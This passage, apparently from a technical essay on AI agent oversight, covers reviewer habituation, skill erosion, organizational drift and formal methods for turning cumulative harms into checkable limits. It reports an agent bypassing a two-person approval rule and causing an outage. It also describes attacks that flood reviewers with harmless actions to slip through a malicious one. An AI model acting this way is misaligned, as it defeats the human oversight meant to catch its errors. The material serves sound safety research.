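The value of *q* depends on the harmful action. A reviewer who would notice the deletion of a database might miss a changed line in a script, so the company has to specify which harms *q* covers. People may also disagree about which actions are harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three AI personas, standing in for human reviewers, label 125 actions by coding agents. The cautious persona labeled 45 safe, and the pragmatic one 87.

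In theory, the modeler can still treat erosion as a bad state by labeling any state with *q*(*s*) below *q*ₘᵢₙ as bad. This works only if the state records how attentive and skilled the overseer is, and a company's logs don't contain that information.

### Measuring a hidden quantity

The logs do contain the approval rate. If a share *p* of requests is harmful, and the reviewer catches each harmful request with probability *q* and never rejects a harmless one, the approval rate is 1 − *pq*. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, the rate is 99.9% with a perfect reviewer and 100% with one who approves everything without reading it. Losing all oversight would therefore raise the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

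Planting known errors is a better test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls these errors canaries and suggests that an overseer who misses one could be given a break, different duties or retraining. It is a position paper and reports no new experiments.

Testing reviewers with canaries is slow if the canaries are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer catches at least 95% of planted errors, a company needs the reviewer to catch 59 in a row. At one per hundred requests, that takes 5,900 requests, by which time the reviewer's attention may have changed. More frequent canaries would shorten the test, but they would also remind reviewers to expect errors, which might make them more alert than usual. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance.

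The people who would measure this erosion are often affected by it themselves. Planting realistic errors to test oversight takes the same skill that may be fading. Good results achieved with AI can also hide the loss of skill. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and predictions based on their assisted scores overestimated how well they would do alone. Because weaker solvers may ask more often, Wu and colleagues also modeled each person's starting ability. People who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more.

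People seem to notice some of this. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a survey, repeated three times, in which confidence in checking AI answers to difficult problems fell from 85.7% to 68.1%. But confidence isn't the same as skill, and it might also have fallen because people learned how often AI is wrong.

### How approval becomes a habit

Some of the best field data comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company is replacing most of its coding agent's permission requests with an automated check. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier rejection rate of 7% for permission requests. The decline could mean that users read less carefully, that the agent makes fewer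 bad requests, or both.

Users are also granting broader permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. A permission rule stays in place until somebody removes it, whereas a tired reviewer may recover overnight. But permissions are much easier to monitor than attention, because anyone can read the rule in a settings file.

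Anthropic also ran something close to a canary test. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

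The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no files of their own to lose, so people guarding a real database may well do better than 13.6%. The decline during a session is more informative, though testers who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasize the weakness of human review, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

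Users can approve fewer actions and still oversee an agent well. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on another Anthropic study, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and more experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Someone who watches the whole task and steps in when it looks wrong may catch more than someone who clicks through a hundred requests. But The Decoder describes the increase in interruptions as small, so it may not make up for the missing approvals.

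Reviewers of finished code show a similar pattern over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who submitted 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. From the lowest to the highest of ten experience levels, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

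Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who trusted the agents more would still inspect the code as closely. But comments measure the problems reviewers report, not how closely they inspect the code. Better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and the code may have improved because all four main agents received updates during the study. Without a measure of code quality, the data can't distinguish habit from justified trust.

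Even an attentive reviewer can't judge a request that doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

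### More review, less safety

If attention is limited, asking for more approvals can make a company less safe. Turan explores this with a simulation, not a study of people. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02\max(0,\ \ell - C)\big)$$

The simulated reviewer is 100% reliable for the first *C* reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With *C* = 25, reliability falls to 50% at the 50th review and reaches its minimum at the 65th.

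An automated guard scores each of the 125 actions and sends the riskiest ones to the reviewer. If it sends too few, dangerous actions go through without review, but if it sends too many, the reviewer tires and approves dangerous ones.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
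| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody fitted that curve to data from real reviewers. Turan also optimistically assumes that a reviewer starts out catching everything, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, if the guard sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the guard sends only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's researchers anticipate this kind of attack on real reviewers.

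The simulation also shows that a usable specification would need the number of reviews, which is easy to record, and the reviewers' real fatigue curve. A company that knew both could calculate *q* from its logs. With *C* = 25 and a required *q* of 90%, the reviewer would have to stop after 30 reviews.

### Skills that fade

Even a rested, attentive reviewer needs to know what a mistake looks like. The most discussed evidence that AI use erodes this knowledge comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system to help detect growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can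 become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes several reasons to doubt that doctors lost that much skill in three months, which would be alarming if true. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. An earlier randomized trial also found that this kind of AI didn't improve detection, which makes it less obvious why doctors would come to depend on it.

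Experiments can rule out differences between patients, but they usually cover much shorter periods. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading problems, about half of them with AI help at first. Everyone did the last three problems alone. The people who had been helped solved 76% of these and skipped more problems than the others, who solved 89%. This is good evidence of an immediate effect, but people who have just lost a helper may try less hard without having forgotten anything.

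The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weaker than the evidence for habitual approval. Both matter for oversight, because an approval provides little assurance if the reviewer could not have recognized a mistake.

### Drift across an organization

Barrett and colleagues describe how a whole organization could lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. They were reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer doesn't intend). That argument relies partly on human oversight.

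In one proposed pathway, teams first use AI for low-risk work such as documentation and testing. It performs well, so they give it more autonomy and check it less, until it writes most of the new software. By then the staff no longer understand the software well enough to recognize a fault, and safety checks designed for the old system may not suit the new one. This can happen even if the AI isn't misaligned.

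The reviewers call such scenarios highly plausible where oversight is weak. They base this on experience in other safety-critical industries, not measurements inside Google, so it is a reason to monitor for drift but not evidence that drift has happened there. It does show a weakness in any safety argument that treats human oversight as fixed. Such an argument may be sound when written but fail a year later, even if the model hasn't changed.

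Records of past incidents provide only indirect evidence that human oversight erodes. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents into 12 overlapping types of failure. They found "accumulated behavioral drift" in 56, but this type covers changes in the agent's behavior rather than in human oversight. For example, customers persuaded an agent running an office vending business to keep cutting its prices until the business went broke.

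Two other categories are closer to the erosion of oversight. In 44 incidents, authority granted for one purpose extended to others. For instance, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access and bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, then took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. In 54 incidents, people came to depend on an AI system, but only five involved a highly autonomous system.

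One of the five was a fatal crash. A driver who had used Tesla's Autopilot regularly for months had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was engaged, despite repeated warnings. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a habit that formed while the system worked as expected. A lapse in supervision rarely gets reported unless something else goes wrong, so the counts from incident databases are weak evidence of how common erosion is.

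Mitchell and colleagues suggest that drift could also reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approval as a training signal. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training could favor confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely. A developer could test this hypothesis by checking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewers tire.

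### When training and rotation stop working

One objection is that this erosion of oversight is reversible, since companies can withdraw permissions and give reviewers breaks, rotate them or retrain them. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, says that bringing back the practice AI displaced is, in principle, a straightforward remedy for lost skill. It also argues that the loss is easy to detect because people do worse on assessments they used to pass, but that is true only if somebody still assesses them without AI.

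Rotating reviewers works well against fatigue. In Turan's model, five reviewers, each with a capacity of 25 actions, could handle all 125 with perfect reliability. But rotation can't make reviewers better than they are when fresh. If fresh reviewers catch only 17% of dangerous commands, a company needs clearer requests, better training or an automated check.

An automated check may catch more than people would, but it gives them less practice. Anthropic's check returns control to the user after it blocks the agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session. The user then has to judge the difficult cases without having practiced on the routine ones. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to take over as the machine improves.

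People may also adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a long plan. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. The first point explains why old habits may not transfer, but it doesn't show that people can't learn new ones. The experienced users who interrupt more often may already be learning them.

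The objection is right about most early erosion. Whether it stays right depends on whether a way back still exists, which is another branching-time condition:

$$\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}\ (q \ge q_{\min})$$

The company must be able to return to adequate oversight from every state it can reach. Tired reviewers and excessive permissions don't violate this condition as long as people have the authority to change the review schedule and the permission settings. The condition can fail when nobody who understands the work is left to train the others. New staff who have always used an agent may never have learned the skill, so restoring the old practice isn't enough.

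A system can also grow faster than its overseers can study it. Suppose a team understands all 100,000 lines of its software. AI agents then add 50,000 lines a month, of which the team can study 10,000. After a year it understands 220,000 of 700,000 lines, or 31%, and the share keeps falling toward 20%. Rotating the reviewers doesn't help, because the team as a whole can't read fast enough. The team could slow the agents down, or rely on good tests instead of reading every line. But if the business can no longer afford to slow the agents down and nobody can check the tests, oversight may be recoverable only in theory.

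Restoring human oversight doesn't undo what happened while it was weak, and a disaster is more likely during that time. A company therefore has to test whether it can restore oversight before it needs to, for instance by having staff do an AI agent's work for a week without the agent.

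## Turning a running total into a bad state

In Turan's simulation, a reviewer who has to stay 90% reliable must stop after 30 requests. A verifier that can only look for bad states can check this rule if the state records how many requests the reviewer has handled, because the 31st request then leads to a bad state. The same method works for overspending and any other harm with a running total that never falls.

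### Adding a counter

Suppose every cost is a whole number of some unit, such as cents, and the limit is *L*. The modeler adds a cost counter *k* to the state. It starts at 0, adds the cost of each step and stops at *L* + 1:

$$k_{t+1} = \min\big(k_t + c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),\ L+1\big)$$

Each state of the new model is a pair (*s*, *k*). An action leads to *s*′ with the same probability as before, and the rule above fixes the new value of the counter:

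$$P'\big((s',k') \mid (s,k),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } k' = \min\big(k + c(s,a,s'),\ L+1\big) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The bad states are the pairs with *k* = *L* + 1. They form a closed set because no cost is negative. A modeler who doesn't care what happens afterwards can merge them into one absorbing state. The flag from the deletion example is the special case in which the event has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.

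The proof that this works is short. Let *C*ₜ be the true total after *t* steps. Then *k*ₜ = min(*C*ₜ, *L* + 1) at every step. This is true at the start, when both are 0. If it is true at step *t* and the total is still within the limit, the counter equals the total, and the rule updates it correctly. If the total has already passed the limit, the counter is at *L* + 1 and stays there, and the total stays above the limit too. The counter therefore reaches *L* + 1 within the horizon exactly when the run's total exceeds *L*. Adding the counter doesn't change the probability of any run, so for every policy

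$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(C(\tau) > L\big) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(k_t = L+1 \text{ for some } t \le H\big)$$

In this example, each of three steps does 1 unit of damage with probability one half, and the limit on total damage is 2. The table shows the probability of each counter value after each step.

| After step | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
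| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

The chance of reaching the bad state in three steps is 1/8, because total damage exceeds 2 only if all three steps add damage. In a fourth step, half of the 3/8 probability at *k* = 2 would move into the bad state and the 1/8 already there would stay, raising the chance of being there to 5/16.

The policy in this equation may depend on the counter, and the worst one usually does. Haase and Kiefer (2014) give a small example in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*. An agent has a total spending limit of $5, and its first step costs $1 or $3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain cost of $3 and a gamble that costs $1 or $6 with equal probability. The best policy takes the certain cost after spending $1 and gambles after spending $3, which keeps the total within the limit 75% of the time.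 No policy that ignores the total does better than 50%.

A verifier looking for the worst case must consider the opposite choices. An agent that gambles after spending $1 and takes the certain cost after spending $3 exceeds the limit 75% of the time. A verifier who considered only policies that ignore the running total would put the worst-case risk at 50%.

### How large the model gets

If the original model has 1,000 states and the limit is $100,000, a counter in cents has about 10 million values, so the new model has about 10 billion states. Storing one 8-byte number per state takes about 80 gigabytes, which is a lot but not impossible.

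A coarser unit makes the model much smaller, but the modeler then has to round each charge. In units of $1,000, the counter needs only the values from 0 to 101, and the model has 102,000 states. Rounding up is safe because the counter is never below the true total, but it can overcount each charge by almost $1,000. An agent that made 101 purchases of one cent each would reach the bad state after spending $1.01. Rounding down can undercount, so an agent could spend $999 at every step without moving the counter.

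The modeler can run the calculation twice, once rounding each charge up and once rounding it down. The true probability lies between the two results, so if both are on the same side of the tolerated risk δ, the company knows whether the risk is tolerable. If they aren't, the modeler needs a smaller unit. Over *n* charges, rounding up to a unit *u* overcounts the total by less than *nu*. With 1,000 charges and a unit of $1, the error is less than $1,000, or 1% of the limit, and the model has about 100 million states.

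Each additional total multiplies the number of states. Suppose the company also limits the agent to 1,000 hours of computing and 100 damaged records. Even with money in units of $1,000, the model then has 1,000 × 102 × 1,002 × 102 states, which is over 10 billion again. Two totals with 10 million possible values each would give 10¹⁷ states, and storing one number per state would take 800 petabytes.

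### Why a shortcut is unlikely

A computer can solve a reachability problem in polynomial time if the model lists every state, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. But the counter makes that list very long. The modeler writes down only 1,000 states and a limit of 10,000,000 cents, which takes 24 binary digits. Adding one digit barely lengthens the description but doubles the largest limit it can express, and the number of counter values grows with the limit. Computer scientists call the running time pseudo-polynomial because it is polynomial in the size of the numbers but exponential in the number of digits.

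Haase and Kiefer studied whether a cleverer method could avoid the long list. They asked how hard it is to decide whether the total stays within a budget with at least a given probability, when the costs and the budget are in binary. Their answers use three classes of yes-or-no problems, each of which contains the one before:

- **PP** contains the problems for which a randomized program, running in polynomial time, says yes with probability at least one half exactly when the correct answer is yes. The margin can be so tiny that running the program many times doesn't reveal which side of one half it is on.
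- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **EXP** contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time.

A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

| Model | Difficulty of the budget problem |
|---|---|
| Markov chain without loops | PP-complete |
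| Markov chain with loops | In PSPACE and PP-hard |
| MDP without loops | PSPACE-complete |
| MDP with loops, one limit | In EXP and PSPACE-hard |
| MDP with loops, combined limits | EXP-complete |

The first row is hard because it requires counting combinations. Suppose an agent considers 50 purchases at different prices and makes each one with probability one half. The chance that it stays within budget is the number of affordable combinations divided by 2⁵⁰, so an exact answer requires counting the affordable ones among about a quadrillion possibilities. The counter avoids checking each combination separately by grouping those with the same total, which helps only if there are far fewer totals than combinations.

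MDPs are harder because the agent's best choice can depend on the total so far, as in the $5 example. If the MDP has no loops, a program can try every action and every outcome in turn, storing only the current path. This takes little memory but possibly exponential time.

For MDPs with loops, Haase and Kiefer prove the problem EXP-complete only for combinations of limits, such as a total that must be at least $500 and at most $550. They leave open whether it is EXP-hard for a single limit. Their MDP results also cover the verifier's version of the problem, deciding whether every policy stays within budget with the required probability.

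The rows without loops matter most for a task with a fixed number of steps. Recording the step number in the state removes every loop, because no run can return to an earlier step. But it also multiplies the number of states by the number of steps.

Only the EXP-complete row rules out a polynomial-time method for certain, because EXP provably contains problems that no such method can solve. The other rows depend on conjectures. If P, the class of problems with polynomial-time methods, equals PSPACE, most of the differences in difficulty between rows would disappear. P would then also equal NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Almost nobody expects this, but Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, still called P ≠ NP a conjecture in late November.

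These results concern exact answers and the worst inputs, but a company often doesn't need an exact answer or a method that handles every input. If the agent's policy is fixed, the company can use about 10,000 simulated runs to estimate the chance of exceeding a limit to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, however many digits the limit has. Simulation is much less help if the company wants a guarantee for every policy, because it can't simulate them all.

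A company may also want to set the smallest budget that suffices in, say, 99% of runs. Haase and Kiefer show that finding it is not much harder than checking a single budget. The company checks the middle of the range, discards the half that can't contain the answer and repeats. If the maximum is $100,000, it finds the answer to the cent within 24 checks.

### Keeping the size of the overshoot

A counter that stops at *L* + 1 loses the size of the overshoot, which CVaR needs. A standard formula shows how to recover it:

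$$\mathrm{CVaR}_p(C) = \min_v\Big(v + \frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - v,\ 0)\big]\Big)$$

For each candidate *v*, the counter only has to track the total up to *v*. Beyond *v*, every dollar adds the same amount to the result, so the verifier can add the overshoot so far to the expected remaining cost from the current state. In *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes*, Piribauer and Baier (2020) call a total a "saturation point" if the best policy no longer depends on the total beyond it. They use one to optimize the CVaR of a running total in pseudo-polynomial time when no cost is negative.

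CVaR is easier to optimize if each run has a single loss at the end, such as $5,000 for a deletion. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that this case can be solved in polynomial time. There are only as many candidates for *v* as there are possible losses, and linear programming, a standard and fast method, can find the best policy for each one. They also prove that CVaR can be optimized in polynomial time for long-run averages.

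With several measures of loss, both problems become NP-hard for MDPs. The proof uses the fact that choosing randomly between two policies can give a higher CVaR than either policy alone. Suppose policy A always costs $5, while policy B costs $10 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise. The average over the worst 20% of cases is $5 for each. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between them, that average rises to $6.25, because the worst 20% now combines B's $10 losses with A's $5 losses. A constraint on CVaR can therefore force the agent to commit to one policy, and several constraints can force many such choices, which are hard to get right together.

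### When the total can fall

The construction fails if refunds are allowed, because a negative charge can bring the net total back below the limit, so the pairs with *k* = *L* + 1 no longer form a closed set. A company could decide that passing the limit even once is bad enough, which would make the state absorbing again. But the agent could still build up unbounded credit, and then no finite counter covers every possible total.

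A fixed horizon solves this problem. If the office agent takes 1,000 steps and each changes the net total by at most $1, the total can't fall below −$1,000. A counter from −1,000 to 551 is enough to check whether the total ever passes $550.

Without a fixed horizon, nobody knows whether any algorithm can always give the answer. Piribauer and Baier (2024), in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, prove this link to a famous open problem for several questions, including:

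- whether the best achievable chance of meeting a limit on the total is above a given value
- whether the same is true of the chance that a resource never runs out, when the agent can both use it up and replenish it
- whether the best achievable CVaR of the total is above a given value.

An algorithm for any of these would also solve the Positivity problem, which is to decide whether a sequence ever goes below zero when each term is a fixed weighted sum of the previous few. For instance, if each term is the previous one minus the one before that, a sequence starting 1, 1 continues 0, −1 and goes below zero at the fourth term. Checking terms one by one will find a negative term if there is one, but can never prove that there isn't.

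The related Skolem problem asks whether such a sequence ever equals zero, and a solution to the Positivity problem would also solve it. *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (November 2026) notes that the Skolem problem is still open after almost 90 years. Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026), in *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem*, show that an algorithm exists if a strengthened version of a well-known conjecture about gaps between primes is true. The search for a zero could then stop at a known position, except in certain degenerate sequences, which a computer can split into simpler ones. But for a sequence that involves no number larger than 12, that position is a number with about 10¹²⁹ digits. So a proof of the conjecture would not give verifiers a practical method, and it would leave the Positivity problem open.

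This barrier is less serious in practice than it sounds. Piribauer and Baier note that existing algorithms can approximate the greatest chance that a resource runs out, and that a polynomial-time method can determine whether some policy is certain to exhaust it. However, they cite a proof that when several totals can rise and fall, the problem of meeting several objectives at once is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve it in every case.

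### Blocking the step that would break the limit

Enforcing a limit while the agent is running is much easier than verifying that the agent will never exceed it. Enforcement software only has to store the current total, which takes 24 bits for a $100,000 limit in cents, and block any charge that would push the total over the limit. A verifier has to consider every total the agent might reach, which requires 10 million counter values for the same limit.

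*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules such software can enforce. It models the software as a gate that sees each action before it takes effect and allows or blocks it. If the gate must stop every violation and never interfere with a run that obeys the rule, it can enforce only safety properties, the rules whose every violation has a bad prefix. The gate must also be able to tell whether the actions so far include a bad prefix. A spending cap meets both conditions. The rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" doesn't, because the gate can't take a payment back if no confirmation comes, and blocking the payment would interfere with runs in which the confirmation would have come.

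Before deploying a set of rules, a company may want to know whether they could ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proves that this problem is in PSPACE for rules whose totals can only rise and whose checks each compare one total with a fixed number. These include spending caps for each recipient, daily quotas (if the gate has a trusted clock) and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

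Like the cost counter, part of Ray's proof relies on the fact that all totals past the largest relevant limit behave alike. The other part avoids keeping a total for every recipient. If the agent can break a per-recipient cap, it can do so by paying just one recipient, so the analysis has to track only one recipient's total, even if the agent pays thousands.

Whether the rules can ever block anything becomes undecidable if they use two counters that can fall as well as rise and can be tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so a method for answering this question would also decide whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do. Rules that compare two rising totals can also make the question undecidable. For example, an agent's total deposits and total withdrawals each only rise, but the difference between them is a balance that can rise and fall.

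A gate can easily enforce these rules by keeping two balances and blocking an overdraft. Undecidability only means that no tool can check every possible set of such rules in advance, though the company may still be able to check its own.

The total is also only as accurate as the gate's measurement of each step. A gate can read the amount of a payment, but to count emails that disclose personal data, it needs something to judge each email. In one of Ray's experiments, a small language model judged an agent's actions one at a time. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the agent's success rate on its tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A counter that relied on such a judge would add up the judge's errors, though the experiment didn't involve running totals.

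### Harms with no exact translation

Some other measures of gradual harm can also be tracked with a counter, but it has to store more than a running total. To check a limit on the total cost over the last 10 steps, the state has to record each of the previous nine costs separately, because the oldest one drops out of the total at each step. If each cost is 0 or 1, the state has 512 possible combinations to track instead of a handful of totals.

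Damage that heals by 10% at each step is harder to track, because the level can take more than a million different values after only 20 steps, even if each step adds either no damage or one unit. Over an unlimited run, no finite counter can record the level exactly. But rounding works well, because rounding errors also shrink by 10% at each step. If the counter rounds the level up to the next hundredth of a unit at every step, it never overestimates by more than a tenth of a unit. With a limit of 11 units, the counter then needs only 1,102 values.

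A limit on the expected total doesn't correspond to any single bad state. When costs are whole numbers, the expected total is the sum of the chances of exceeding every possible limit:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \sum_{L=0}^{\infty} \Pr(C > L)$$

In the three-step example, the chances that the running total exceeds 0, 1 and 2 are 7/8, 1/2 and 1/8, which add up to the expected total of 1.5. The chance of reaching a bad state defined by one of these thresholds is only one term of that sum.

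No counter can exactly translate a limit on the long-run average into a bad state for individual runs. Such a limit has no bad prefix, so there is no point at which the counter could enter a bad state. For the same reason, Ray's gate can't enforce the limit without sometimes blocking a run that would have met it.

A verifier can still calculate the probability that the average is too high if the policy is fixed and the model is finite. Křetínský and Meggendorfer use the fact that every run of such a Markov chain, except for a set of runs with total probability zero, ends up in one of several closed sets and visits all its states again and again. Within each set *R*ᵢ, almost every run has the same long-run average *a*ᵢ. The chance of exceeding a limit *a* is therefore the chance of ending up in a set whose average is too high:

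$$\Pr(A > a) = \sum_{i:\, a_i > a} \Pr(\text{the run reaches } R_i)$$

Suppose the office agent eventually settles into either a careful routine that wastes 10 cents per step on average or a careless one that wastes 60 cents. If the limit on average waste is 50 cents per step, the chance of breaking it equals the chance of settling into the careless routine, so a verifier can treat that routine as a bad state. The two outcomes don't coincide in every possible run, though. If the careless routine wastes $1 at each step with probability 60%, a run could in principle enter it and never waste another dollar, although the chance of that is zero. Treating the careless routine as a bad state also fails if somebody later changes the agent's policy, because the agent may then be able to leave that routine.

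A company that wants a rule it can enforce has to limit the total over a fixed number of steps instead, because a counter can check that limit.

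## What a limit leaves out of a gradual harm

It is tempting to think that a company loses nothing by turning a running total into a bad state. The argument has three premises:

1. A run that exceeds its limit does so after a finite number of steps.
2. A counter can record that this has happened.
3. Nothing about the damage matters except whether it exceeds the limit.

If all three are true, a gradual harm is a bad state that takes a long time to reach, and companies need only one kind of specification.

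The first two premises hold for any measurable total that can only rise. But no finite record can prove that a long-run average has broken its limit, a total with unlimited credit needs an infinite counter, and nobody can measure a reviewer's attention. The argument can exclude these cases and still cover most spending, data loss and computing use. Its main error is assuming that only the breach of the limit matters.

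### How far past the limit

Suppose a company sets a damage limit of $250,000 and has to choose between three policies. Policy A has a 1% chance of causing $260,000 in damage and otherwise causes none. Policy B has a 1% chance of causing $10 million in damage and otherwise causes none. Policy C always causes exactly $249,000 in damage.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach | 1% | 1% | 0 |
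| Expected damage | 2.6 | 100 | 249 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 260 | 10,000 | 249 |

No bound on the chance of a breach distinguishes A from B. If the company tolerates a 1% chance, all three policies pass. If it tolerates any less, only C passes, although C does about 96 times as much damage as A on average.

Banks and investors know this problem from value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds with no more than a chosen probability. Bounding the chance of a breach is the same as bounding value-at-risk. Křetínský and Meggendorfer note that critics have called the measure "seductive, but dangerous" because it doesn't account for how bad the outliers are. At the 1% level, value-at-risk is 249 for C. It is zero for A and B, since each does damage in only 1% of runs. A company that ranked its policies this way would prefer B to C and accept a 1% chance of losing 40 times its limit.

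One defense is that some catastrophes do have a threshold. If the company has only $250,000 in reserve, either 260 or 10,000 units of damage will bankrupt it. But under policy B it would also leave about $9.75 million unpaid, a much larger loss for its creditors. The defense works better where the damage stops at the limit, as it does when a mail server is full.

A better defense is that the company can stop the agent at the limit. If the damage comes in small steps, the total then ends just above 250 instead of reaching 10,000. This works when software can see each charge before it goes through. It fails when the damage comes all at once, when the bill arrives a day late, or when servers keep running after the agent has stopped. If nothing stops the agent, the limit can make matters worse. An agent that has already done 251 units of damage can't undo the breach, so if its training penalized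 only breaches, it has no reason to prefer stopping at 251 to continuing to 10,000.

Policy C raises the opposite problem. If 249 units of damage is unacceptable, the company should have set a lower limit, but with a limit of 200 the agent could still do 199 every time. An agent that earns more reward by using more of its allowance will tend to learn to use all of it. Sometimes that is fine, since a company that gives an agent a travel budget expects it to buy tickets. A limit works well when the company would willingly accept everything below it, but poorly for harm the company would rather not have at all.

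### Two hundred more steps

The office agent wastes a dollar on half its steps, and at each step it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting the records. Suppose the company keeps it running past 1,000 steps and changes nothing else.

| Steps | Chance of a deletion | Average waste | Chance of wasting more than $550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | $500 | 0.07% |
| 1,050 | 10.0% | $525 | 6% |
| 1,100 | 10.4% | $550 | 49% |
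| 1,150 | 10.9% | $575 | 93% |
| 1,200 | 11.3% | $600 | 99.8% |

Going from 1,000 to 1,200 steps raises the average waste by 20% and the risk of a deletion by about 19%, but it raises the chance of breaching the spending limit from almost zero to almost one. A verifier who checked 1,000 steps would approve this agent, and one who checked 1,200 would reject it, although the agent behaves the same way throughout.

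This happens because the total is predictable. Its standard deviation is only about $17, so nearly every run passes $550 within the same short stretch of steps. The breach probability is a good warning that this stretch is coming but a poor measure of how much worse things get during it.

Removing the horizon doesn't help. If the agent does an average of μ units of damage per step, independently at each step, the law of large numbers gives

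$$\frac{C_t}{t} \to \mu > 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Pr(C_t > L \text{ for some } t) = 1 \text{ for every limit } L$$

Steady damage eventually exceeds any fixed limit. An agent that wastes a cent a day and one that wastes $1 million an hour both breach it with probability 1, so this probability doesn't distinguish them. The time until the breach is a more useful measure. It is about *L*/μ steps, where *L* is the limit and μ is the average damage per step.

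A constant risk of deletion also becomes a certainty if the agent runs forever, as it did in Dhodapkar and Pishori's model. Asking whether a harm ever happens, with no time limit, is informative only if the risk or the waste tapers off. If the office agent's chance of a deletion halved every 1,000 steps, its risk of ever deleting the records would be about 18%. If its waste halved on the same schedule, the total over all time would average $1,000, and it might or might not pass $1,050.

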